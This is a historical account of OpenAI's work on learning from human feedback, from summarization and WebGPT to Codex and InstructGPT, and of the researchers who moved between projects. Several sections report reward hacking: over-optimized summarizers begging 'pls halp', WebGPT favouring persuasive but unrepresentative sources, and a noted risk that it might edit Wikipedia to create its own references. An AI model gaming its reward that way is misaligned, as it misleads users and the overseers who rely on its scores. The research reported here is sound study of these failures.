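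At a divergence of 250, the policy summarized a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics like this: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The summary continued with a complaint about a "policy" and ended with "pls". Summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a girlfriend followed nearly the same template, and many ended with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the gist of each post.

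The over-optimized policy's begging may have exploited an extreme form of a reward-model weakness that appeared in other tests. The researchers took human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to them. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two-thirds of the time. The larger reward model did so about a quarter of the time.

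"Learning to summarize from human feedback" measured the problem seen in CoastRunners. Training first improved the summaries, but when it went too far, it produced gibberish. The score did not show when the summaries began to get worse, so finding that point required new human judgments.

Hand-written metrics fail in the same way. When the team optimized ROUGE, summary quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

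KL divergence also doesn't measure the danger of over-optimizing the reward model equally well for every method, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. The simplest alternative to PPO is to generate N summaries and keep the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.2 for 512 candidates. When this method and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers rated their summaries about equally, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

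Collecting enough human judgments to map such curves in detail was too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model that labeled the data used to train other reward models. John Schulman was also the lead author of the PPO paper. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* treats this pattern as typical of RLHF, with training reward continuing to rise while other evaluations peak and then decline.

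### Rebuilding the pipeline in the open

In a second reproduction, also published in 2024, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 pipeline with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), each with four random seeds. They used one step size for every stage, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good value for each stage separately.

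The main result held up. Larger models produced better summaries, and the two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged those comparisons, so the figure isn't comparable to the 70 percent that OpenAI's model won with human labelers. The new models also wrote longer summaries after PPO, but they beat their supervised versions at every length.

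Two of the runs with the smallest model earned more reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but won less than 20 percent of comparisons. They ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and one policy had begun to write words without spaces between them. Both runs used a β of 0.05. OpenAI's final models used the same value and ended at 14 and 18, so the same β does not guarantee the same divergence. The problem may have been the reward model, which at this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of comparisons, against 73 and 77 percent for the larger ones.

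Huang and colleagues list 25 details of the implementation, several of which concern how a summary ends. The reward model learns to score only the special token that marks the end of a text, so its output at any other token is meaningless. If a summary reaches the length limit without that token, the program assigns a fixed score of −1, so the policy learns to finish within the limit. A common programming shortcut uses the same token to fill empty space in a batch, but training then ignores the token and the model never learns to stop.

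The researchers also compared the fine-tuned models' choice of tokens with the pretrained model's. Most tokens were already the pretrained model's first choice, and the changes came mainly at the beginning and end of a summary. This suggests that most of the ability to summarize came from pretraining, and that human feedback changed how the models used it.

### What human judgment cost

Training the larger 2020 model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, or roughly two minutes or more on each, while a pair of clips in 2017 took a few seconds.

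The supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, so some of the advantage of human feedback may have come from better data. For a fair test, OpenAI would have had to pay the same labelers to spend the same amount of time writing good summaries, and then train a model to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues called this prohibitively expensive.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's next summarization project, tested whether labelers' time was better spent writing summaries of short book passages or comparing them. The same labelers did both. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to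 collect. They were therefore the better use of labelers' time, but only once the model could already write fairly well.

### Summarizing books that labelers had not read

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented the book project as a test of how people might supervise AI on tasks that are too long or difficult for them to judge directly. A person can check a summary of a Reddit post in minutes, but labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book. Wu and colleagues cited the CoastRunners post to explain why they didn't settle for a measure that was easier to calculate.

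Their solution was a simple version of amplification. A program splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 summarizes each one. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, the model summarizes the result, and the process repeats until one summary remains. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* describes an example in which *Romeo and Juliet* shrinks from 25,433 words to 5,809, then 692, then 116.

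Labelers compared summaries at each level using only the text the model had been given at that level, either a passage of the book or a set of earlier summaries. A single task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a whole book. The team also addressed the bias toward length by asking labelers how good each summary was for its length, and after that length had no significant effect on their ratings.

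For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen. They gave just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and more than 15 percent a 5. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones. They often read like lists of events, and mistakes in lower-level summaries carried through to the final one. Training on every level of the process worked no better than training on its first small section, and the last model trained on every level got worse for reasons the team couldn't determine.

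Dividing the task also removed context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance with her. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler who checked the summary against that passage alone could easily have approved it.

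## The end of the robotics team and the move of researchers to language models, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI decided to stop robotics research in October 2020, a year after it announced that its robot hand had solved a Rubik's Cube. The usual date for the closure is July 2021, because that is when the public learned of it. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, mentioned it on the Gradient Dissent podcast, in the episode *What could make AI conscious?*, and described the change as recent. VentureBeat reported the news, and the trade press followed, including *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) on July 20. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had made the decision "last October" and moved the team to other projects.

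In October 2020, OpenAI had recently introduced GPT-3 and had published its successful summarization paper the month before. It released ChatGPT two years later.

### The reasons people gave

Zaremba's main reason for ending the robotics team was a shortage of data. He said on Gradient Dissent that OpenAI's learning methods made great progress wherever data was plentiful, but that robotics had too little. GPT-3 had learned from existing text and could do many tasks as soon as pretraining ended, while nobody had a comparable record of robots handling objects. For this reason, he had come to see pretraining as a much more efficient way to produce ability than simulated practice.

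Video might have filled the gap, but processing it took too much computation. Zaremba pointed out that a single word conveys a lot of information in very few bits. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 16 bits to specify, while one uncompressed color image of 200 by 200 pixels takes 960,000, and a robot needs several images a second. Even if OpenAI could train a large enough video model, the model might run too slowly to control a robot in real time. Zaremba preferred to work in fields with one or two unsolved problems, and robotics had several.

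He still believed in the team's work. He said he would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company, but its mission was to build artificial general intelligence. If he were starting again, he would hire many people, record a million examples of movements and train a model on them. He still thought reinforcement learning was very powerful, but he kept being surprised by how much supervised learning could do.

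The spokesperson instead emphasized that the company had found that other approaches, "such as reinforcement learning with human feedback," led to faster progress in its reinforcement learning research.

VentureBeat suggested commercial pressure as a third reason. Robotics was expensive, and well-known projects had failed to pay for themselves. Rethink Robotics had closed, and Honda had retired its Asimo robot. Meanwhile, by 2021 more than 300 apps used OpenAI's GPT-3, which produced 4.5 billion words a day, and Microsoft had an exclusive license to it. This was the reporter's interpretation, and VentureBeat quoted nobody at OpenAI who gave money as the reason.

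### How well the reasons fit the evidence

Zaremba's reason and the spokesperson's are compatible, because human feedback worked on language only after pretraining had produced a model that could write. Zaremba said that other techniques might follow pretraining. He also said that OpenAI had started its human-feedback work for safety reasons and then found that it made models more capable, which helps explain why the spokesperson presented human feedback as a better route for reinforcement learning in general.

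The claim of faster progress is plausible too. Training the larger 2020 summarizer with PPO took about 320 GPU-days. The 64 GPUs that updated the Rubik's Cube policy used that much GPU time every five days and ran for several months, while nearly 30,000 processor cores ran simulations. This comparison understates what the language work required, since it leaves out pretraining and thousands of hours of human labeling. But OpenAI was already paying for pretraining, and it could use one pretrained model for many experiments.

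However, more of the robotics researchers went on to work on Codex, a model that wrote computer code and was trained without reinforcement learning, than on human feedback. Of the 18 people who wrote the Rubik's Cube paper, eight also co-wrote OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, and only one co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Codex fits Zaremba's argument about data better than human feedback does, because programmers had already put an enormous amount of code online.

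Bob McGrew's account weakens the commercial explanation without ruling it out. McGrew, who helped lead the robotics work, told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had not pursued it for commercial reasons and that it was "a demonstration of the power of machine learning." He had taught a robot to play checkers in 2016 and concluded that such work was very far from becoming a product. OpenAI's leaders therefore had no reason to be disappointed in 2020 that the robot hand was earning nothing. But the work still required staff and computers, and after GPT-3 OpenAI had a more valuable use for them.

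The timing is not clear evidence of pressure from Microsoft, either. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, three months before OpenAI showed its robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube and 15 months before it gave up robotics. VentureBeat mistakenly placed the investment about a year before its own article, which makes it look closer to the decision than it was.

McGrew also recalled that once OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its plans seemed fairly obvious: scale up pretraining, extend the models to images, and eventually build one that could use a computer. He did not mention robots. He was speaking in 2025, when it was easy to see which plans had worked, but his account is consistent with Zaremba's remark that OpenAI started all sorts of projects in its early years and narrowed its focus as its ideas became clearer. The most likely explanation for the move is that after GPT-3 the same people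 could make faster progress on something else, although robotics had not stopped working.

### John Schulman's change of direction

GPT-3 also changed the plans of John Schulman, PPO's lead author. He told TalkRL that he was "blown away by how smart it was" and realized that the next frontier was making language models useful. He remained interested in reinforcement learning but no longer thought solving its benchmarks was enough.

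The safety group had started working on language models two years earlier for its own reasons, when the models could barely hold a conversation. Schulman was responding to a model that already contained a lot of knowledge but was hard to direct.

He also came to think that the quality of the human data often mattered more than details of the algorithm. He worried less about random mistakes than about consistent biases, such as people's preference for longer answers. A large, noisy dataset can be as good as a small, clean one, but collecting more data does not remove a bias that most labelers share.

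### WebGPT

Schulman put this approach into practice in WebGPT, which he led jointly with Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and Suchir Balaji. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. It worked like this:

1. A program gives the model a written summary of the situation, including the question and the part of the web page it has reached.
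2. The model replies with a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll down or quote a passage.
3. The program carries out the command and writes a new summary. The model has no other memory of what it did before.
4. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it writes an answer based on the passages it quoted, with references to them.

Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five," where people ask about anything from science to history. The labelers often knew nothing about the subject, so they could not easily tell whether an answer was true. They could at least use the quotations to check whether the sources supported the answer.

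Judging was still slow. Schulman said one comparison might take half an hour. The labelers also rated each answer's coherence and accuracy, among other qualities, but the researchers gained little from using these ratings and trained the reward model only on the overall verdict. Schulman called this frustrating, since half an hour of careful work yielded about one bit of information.

The training method came from the 2020 summarization project. The researchers first trained the model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used PPO with a KL penalty to raise the scores it gave the model's answers. For the new task, they also had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotations after each complete episode of browsing and answering. Because writing an answer took far fewer steps than finding the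 sources, the extra answers roughly halved the experience the model needed.

The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question with the model trained on demonstrations and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, without using PPO. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. In a separate test, new labelers preferred its answers, with the references removed, to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69 percent of the time.

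The two methods used the same reward model but produced different gains over the model trained only on demonstrations:

| Method | Preferred to the demonstration-trained model |
|---|---|
| PPO | 58% |
| Best of 64 answers | 68% |

Combining PPO with choosing the best of 64 answers gave little benefit over choosing alone. Nakano and colleagues suggested several explanations. Choosing among many attempts lets the model visit more websites and evaluate afterward which visits were useful. PPO makes a model's behavior less varied, which reduces the benefit of making many attempts. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers produced without PPO, so PPO may have exploited more of its errors.

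Another reason for caution was that much of PPO's apparent early advantage over the model trained on demonstrations disappeared when the researchers tuned that simpler model more carefully. OpenAI had started Baselines in 2017 to prevent this kind of unfair comparison.

PPO is still attractive in practice because the trained model needs to write only one answer to each question, whereas the alternative needs 64. Nakano and colleagues found that PPO helped somewhat when compute was too limited to generate the extra answers.

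WebGPT also created new ways to exploit the reward. Because the reward depended on persuading labelers, training could favor convincing references even when they were unrepresentative. One answer cited an unreliable source for the claim that a person can make a wish come true "by the power of thought." Nakano and colleagues proposed using debate to make a model look for evidence on both sides. They also noted that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reference for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior. WebGPT could only search and follow existing links, so they considered the immediate risk very low.

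The project had roots in both of OpenAI's earlier lines of research. Schulman traced it partly to World of Bits, the early attempt to control a browser from pixels, and partly to GPT-3's tendency to make up facts. Nakano and colleagues credit Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei with suggesting factual inaccuracy as a topic. The first version answered trivia questions, and it worked so easily that the team moved on to longer answers.

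Its 18 authors had similarly mixed backgrounds. Schulman and Christopher Hesse had both worked on Baselines, and Hesse had also worked on OpenAI Five. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang came from the summarization project and advised on this one. The safety group had adopted PPO, which Schulman and his colleagues developed, in 2019, and by 2021 Schulman was using the group's method for collecting human judgments and learning from them.

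### From robots and games to Codex

Many more people from games and robotics worked on Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on public code from GitHub. They collected the code from 54 million repositories in May 2020 and kept 159 gigabytes of Python. OpenAI therefore already had the kind of data Zaremba wanted when it gave up robotics five months later.

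Codex learned by predicting the next token, as GPT-3 had. To test it, the researchers wrote 164 programming problems, each with a description of what a short program should do and a set of automatic tests the program had to pass. The largest model solved 28.8 percent of the problems on its first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, the model solved 70.2 percent of the problems at least once.

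A computer could therefore score a program almost as easily as a game of Dota 2, without asking people which program they preferred. But Chen and colleagues used the tests to measure success and did not train the model with PPO to pass them. A version trained further on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7 percent of the problems on its first attempt.

Former robotics researchers were prominent in the project. Chen and colleagues list six equal contributors first. Two of them, Jerry Tworek and Qiming Yuan, had worked on the Rubik's Cube, and a third, Henrique Pondé de Oliveira Pinto, had worked on OpenAI Five. McGrew and Zaremba were also authors. Zaremba had told Gradient Dissent that he was already managing other teams, which had made progress he could not yet discuss. He may have meant Codex, which OpenAI described publicly that month. The robotics team also supplied managers,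 including McGrew, who later became head of research.

The move from robotics to work on OpenAI's API, the service through which developers pay to use its models, is less clear. Peter Welinder and Alex Ray, who had both worked on the robot hand, later co-authored the InstructGPT paper. Most of the prompts used in that project came from people testing models through the API, but this does not show who built or ran the API.

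Some researchers had moved to language models before the robotics team closed, and the closure accelerated the shift. Seven of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, as listed by Stiennon and colleagues, had also worked on PPO, Baselines, OpenAI Five or the robot hand. They include Mateusz Litwin from the Rubik's Cube project and Christopher Berner from OpenAI Five.

### What the author lists show

The same comparison can show how many people moved from games and robotics to human feedback. The author lists for PPO, Baselines, OpenAI Five, the block experiment and the Rubik's Cube contain 52 different people. None of them co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences. The table shows which of them co-wrote the later work, including *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT. For Codex, the table gives only the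 number of people in common.

| Work | Authors | Also on the 2019 GPT-2 paper | Also on the 2020 summary paper | Also on Codex, 2021 | Also on InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2017 | 5 | Radford | Radford | 1 | Schulman |
| Baselines, 2017 | 10 | Radford | Radford | 4 | Schulman |
| Block, 2018 | 16 | None | None | 5 | Ray, Welinder |
| Rubik's Cube, 2019 | 18 | None | None | 8 | Welinder |
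| OpenAI Five, 2019 | 25 | None | None | 8 | None |
| Human preferences, 2017 | 6 | Amodei, Brown, Christiano | Amodei, Christiano | 2 | Christiano, Leike |
| GPT-2 preferences, 2019 | 8 | Same paper | Amodei, Christiano, Radford, Stiennon, Jeff Wu, Ziegler | 2 | Christiano, Jeff Wu |
| Summaries, 2020 | 9 | Six, as in the row above | Same paper | 2 | Christiano, Lowe, Ouyang, Jeff Wu |

Matching people by surname alone would give some false matches. Yuhuai Wu worked on Baselines, while Jeff Wu worked on language. Susan Zhang of OpenAI Five, Lei Zhang of the Rubik's Cube project and Chong Zhang of InstructGPT are also three different people.

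Of the 52 people from games and robotics, only Alec Radford, who was already OpenAI's leading language researcher, co-wrote any of the 2019 or 2020 language papers. Three of the 52, Schulman, Ray and Welinder, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which does not mark any of them as a primary author. Schulman said he was not a core contributor but helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure and some details of the training.

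By contrast, 19 of the 52 co-wrote the Codex paper. Almost none of the people who had used PPO on games and robots helped apply it to language models in 2019. When many of them later moved to language models, most worked on Codex, which did not use PPO.

The author lists show little about how much each person contributed. Berner et al. and Akkaya et al. list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't distinguish an engineer who worked on a project for years from one who helped briefly. A single shared author can also make the connection between projects look stronger than it was. Radford accounts for every match between the first two rows of the table and the two early language papers.

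Author lists also leave out some people who helped. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues thanked Scott Gray, from OpenAI Five, for help with low-precision training, which saves memory and time by storing numbers less exactly. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues thanked Gray for fast GPU code and credited Berner, Hesse and Litwin, among others, with improving and maintaining the computers they used. Engineers from the game and robotics projects therefore supported the human-feedback work without being listed as authors. Code can also move between teams when its programmers do not, as the PPO2 code did.

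Another connection may have been through Scale AI, which supplied the labelers in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues thanked Shariq Hashme "at Scale" for work on data collection, and the Dota paper lists a Shariq Hashme as an author. The name is unusual, so this is probably the same person. If so, someone who had worked on the Dota agent, which was trained with a hand-written reward function, later helped collect human judgments to use in place of one.

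### Departures to Anthropic and elsewhere

While researchers from games and robotics were moving to language models, several people who had started the human-feedback work were leaving OpenAI. Amodei, who had co-written the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, left with a group of colleagues to found Anthropic. McGrew places their departure before OpenAI began seriously developing reasoning models in 2021. The Codex paper by Chen and colleagues, published in July 2021, lists Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Nicholas Joseph as Anthropic employees who had done their work on it at OpenAI.

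Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 and 2019 preference papers and was first author of the GPT-3 paper, also co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who had called for social scientists to help with AI safety, also joined. Christiano left for the Alignment Research Center after contributing to InstructGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who had started the language group in 2018, had already moved to DeepMind.

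Four of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper had therefore left by the time OpenAI published InstructGPT in early 2022. Their departures also separated people who had worked together on projects that were not yet public. McGrew recalled an early OpenAI project on models that could use a computer. One person who worked on it went to Anthropic, and another later developed Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent.

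OpenAI still had people who knew how to train models on human judgments. Jeff Wu had worked on the 2019 and 2020 papers, and Ouyang and Ryan Lowe had worked on the 2020 paper. Jan Leike, who had helped develop the original method at DeepMind in 2017, had since joined OpenAI. Leike and Lowe led the alignment team that trained InstructGPT.

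## InstructGPT, 2021 to 2022

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI's alignment team trained to follow written instructions. The team used the same three stages as the 2020 summarization project: training on example answers, training a reward model on comparisons, and PPO. InstructGPT had to handle any request a person might type, such as a story, a list of baby names or an explanation of code, whereas the 2020 project only covered summarization. Most of the requests used in the later stages came from OpenAI's customers.

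GPT-3 was bad at following instructions because it had learned to continue text, and on the web the text after an instruction is often not an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Users could get better results from GPT-3 by starting the prompt with a few sample questions and answers, but John Schulman said on the TalkRL podcast that writing such prompts is an art and may not bring out the model's best performance.

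### Prompts from OpenAI's customers

People seldom typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3, so labelers had to write the first ones. They made up some tasks freely and based others on uses described in applications for API access. OpenAI trained early InstructGPT models only on labelers' example answers and offered them in the Playground, a web page where customers could try out models. It then used the prompts customers typed there as training data.

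A notice in the Playground told users that OpenAI might train on what they entered. The team did not use data from customers' finished products. It took at most 200 prompts from any one user, removed personal information from the training prompts, and took test prompts only from customers who had contributed no training data.

About 46 percent of the customer prompts were requests to generate text. Another 12 percent were general questions, 11 percent were requests for ideas and 8 percent were chats. Only 4 percent were requests for a summary.

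### Example answers and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Because the prompts could be about sensitive subjects, the team tested how well candidates recognized toxic, sexual, violent or political material and answered delicate questions. It also checked whether candidates ranked answers as the researchers did, with 75 percent agreement as a rough minimum.

| Stage | What labelers provided for each prompt | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers |
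|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | An example answer | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

The first number overstates the variety of the examples because the team made several prompts from some instructions by attaching different sample questions and answers.

A labeler who ranks several answers at once produces many comparisons after reading the prompt only once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave at least 199,000 pairs before the team dropped ties. The 2020 project had collected about 65,000 comparisons, one pair at a time.

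These pairs are not independent, however. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model met the same answers again and again and overfit within a single pass through the data. The solution was to process all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) · Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse)

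Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 1.5, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Only B and C are in the wrong order. The loss is 0.97 for that pair and between 0.08 and 0.47 for the other five, so the average is 0.36. Training mostly pushes B's score up and C's down. This method also takes less computation, because the reward model has to score each answer only once.

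OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable, which made it a poor choice for initializing the value function. Using a reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In early tests, the smaller reward model led to equally good policies.

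To check whether a reward model learned more than the preferences of particular labelers, the team divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers in those four groups 72 percent of the time, and those of the fifth group 70 percent of the time. Labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

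### The PPO stage

Each PPO episode was one customer prompt and one answer. The team trained for about 256,000 episodes, or roughly eight answers to each prompt, compared with a million episodes in 2020. The program collected 512 answers at a time, divided them into eight groups and trained on each group once. The OpenAI Five team had also tried to use its data only once, but earlier language projects had made four passes. The clip range was still 0.2.

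The KL penalty remained necessary. Labelers gave the answers low ratings both when the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0 and when it was 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

### The loss of ability and the pretraining mix

PPO made the model better at following instructions but worse at some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for ability lost in making a model do what people want. They worried that if the tax was high, developers would instead use more capable models that followed people's intentions less well.

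The team reduced the loss by continuing to train the model on GPT-3's pretraining text during PPO. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. Each test has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Example answers only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
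| DROP, questions that often need arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The combined training objective was:

objective(φ) = E_RL [ r_θ(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E_pretrain [ log π_RL(x) ]

The first half is the objective from 2020, which is the reward model's score r_θ minus the KL penalty, here with β = 0.02. π_RL is the policy in training, with parameters φ, and π_SFT is the supervised model it started from. E_RL is the average over customer prompts x and the policy's own answers y. In the second half, which is new, E_pretrain is the average over passages x from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π_RL(x) is the log-probability that the policy gives to such a passage. γ = 27.8 sets the weight of this pretraining term and is unrelated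 to PPO's discount factor, which has the same symbol.

The second part of the objective rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. For each minibatch, OpenAI computed one gradient from PPO and one from the pretraining text, multiplied the second by γ, and added them. OpenAI called the resulting models PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to them.

As an alternative to mixing in pretraining passages, the team tested a stronger KL penalty on the smallest policy to keep it close to the original GPT-3. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty was likely inadequate because it compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. It measures little about how the policy handles other kinds of text, which the pretraining passages cover directly.

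Mixing pretraining text into PPO doubled the training time, because the program used eight pretraining passages for every PPO episode. It could also reinforce undesirable patterns in that text, and it did not fully restore the performance lost in fine-tuning. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. The model trained on example answers alone scored 15.8, so most of that loss came from the supervised stage rather than from PPO.

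### What labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With both models at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida competed to find that prompt. Each spent an hour trying out prompts on GPT-3, and the reward model's scores decided the winner.

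Labelers preferred the supervised model to the prompted GPT-3, and preferred the models trained with PPO to both, so the example answers and the comparisons both helped. Adding pretraining text to the PPO training made little difference to labelers' preferences.

The result for the smallest model concerns how useful its answers were and does not mean it matched the largest GPT-3 in knowledge or skill. On HellaSwag, for example, it scored 55.9 with solved examples, against 79.1 for the largest GPT-3. But much of GPT-3's ability was of little use to people when it replied to their question with another question.

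A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This preference also held on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse there.

OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78 and 79 percent of the time, respectively. Standard tasks, such as classification, tend to have answers that a program can check. But classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of customers' prompts, while 57 percent asked for ideas or open-ended writing. No formula could score most of what customers wanted, which supports the case for using human judgments.

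### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, labelers found invented information in 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers and 41 percent of GPT-3's.

The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat popular misconceptions, is weaker. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the conference version later that year, they wrote only "more often". They thanked two outside researchers for pointing out that automatic scoring exaggerated the gain. Human judges found a small improvement, except that the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

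Toxicity depended on the instruction. The team gave the models the start of a sentence to complete and used an automatic tool to rate the result from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most toxic. These are the averages for the largest models:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

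InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at producing either respectful or offensive text on request. Jan Leike made a similar point when OpenAI announced the models, saying that they followed instructions so well that someone could easily make them more racist or sexist (Fortune, 2022).

InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 in bias. The tests used pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". The researchers calculated how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences, using entropy, and counted lower entropy as more bias. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 96 to 4 percent has about 0.24 bits. On one such test, CrowS-Pairs, InstructGPT and the largest GPT-3 both averaged 0.41 bits. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT fell to 0.24 and GPT-3 only to 0.36. But the measure cannot distinguish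 a preference for a stereotype from a preference for its opposite. The researchers thought that the instructed models might just be more certain of their choices, whether stereotypical or not.

Some of InstructGPT's mistakes probably came from the feedback itself. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The team had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that the reward model had learned from this to favor hedging in general. The copied summaries of 2019 were also an unintended result of a sensible instruction to labelers.

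### How much reinforcement learning it took

Training InstructGPT with PPO took far less computing than pretraining GPT-3 or training OpenAI Five:

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretraining | 3,640 |
| OpenAI Five, up to its match against the world champions | 770 |
| Rerun, the second Dota agent | 150 |
| InstructGPT, PPO with pretraining text | 60 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on example answers only | 4.9 |

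The PPO run used about 1.6 percent as much computing as pretraining and one-thirteenth as much as OpenAI Five. That total includes the computing for pretraining text mixed into the run, which doubled the training time. If computing grew in proportion, PPO alone needed about 30 petaflop/s-days.

The comparison with OpenAI Five is rough because Berner and colleagues counted only the GPUs that updated the network, and Ouyang and colleagues did not specify what their figure includes. Counting everything would probably widen the gap, since InstructGPT had no game to simulate, although it needed people to write and rank answers.

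OpenAI Five and InstructGPT differed much more in the amount of experience they trained on than in the amount of computing they used. InstructGPT's answers could be at most about 1,000 tokens long, so its 256,000 episodes contained at most about 256 million tokens. OpenAI Five learned from roughly 1 million steps of play per second, and at that rate it would have processed 256 million steps in about four minutes. Each step required far more computation for InstructGPT, because its network had about 1,100 times as many parameters.

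The method did not need reinforcement learning on the scale of OpenAI's game projects because, unlike OpenAI Five, which had to learn Dota 2 from its own experience, GPT-3 could already write stories and answer questions before PPO began. The small amount of feedback mainly taught it when to do so. One sign of this is that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and often follow instructions in other languages, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data, which was more than 96 percent English. But in one case, when asked for a story in Swedish, it wrote one mostly in English.

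Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on training with human feedback was a better investment than building larger models. Their figures support this conclusion for models that already existed in 2022, but do not show that OpenAI could have skipped pretraining, which produced the abilities that the feedback brought out.

### Who did the work

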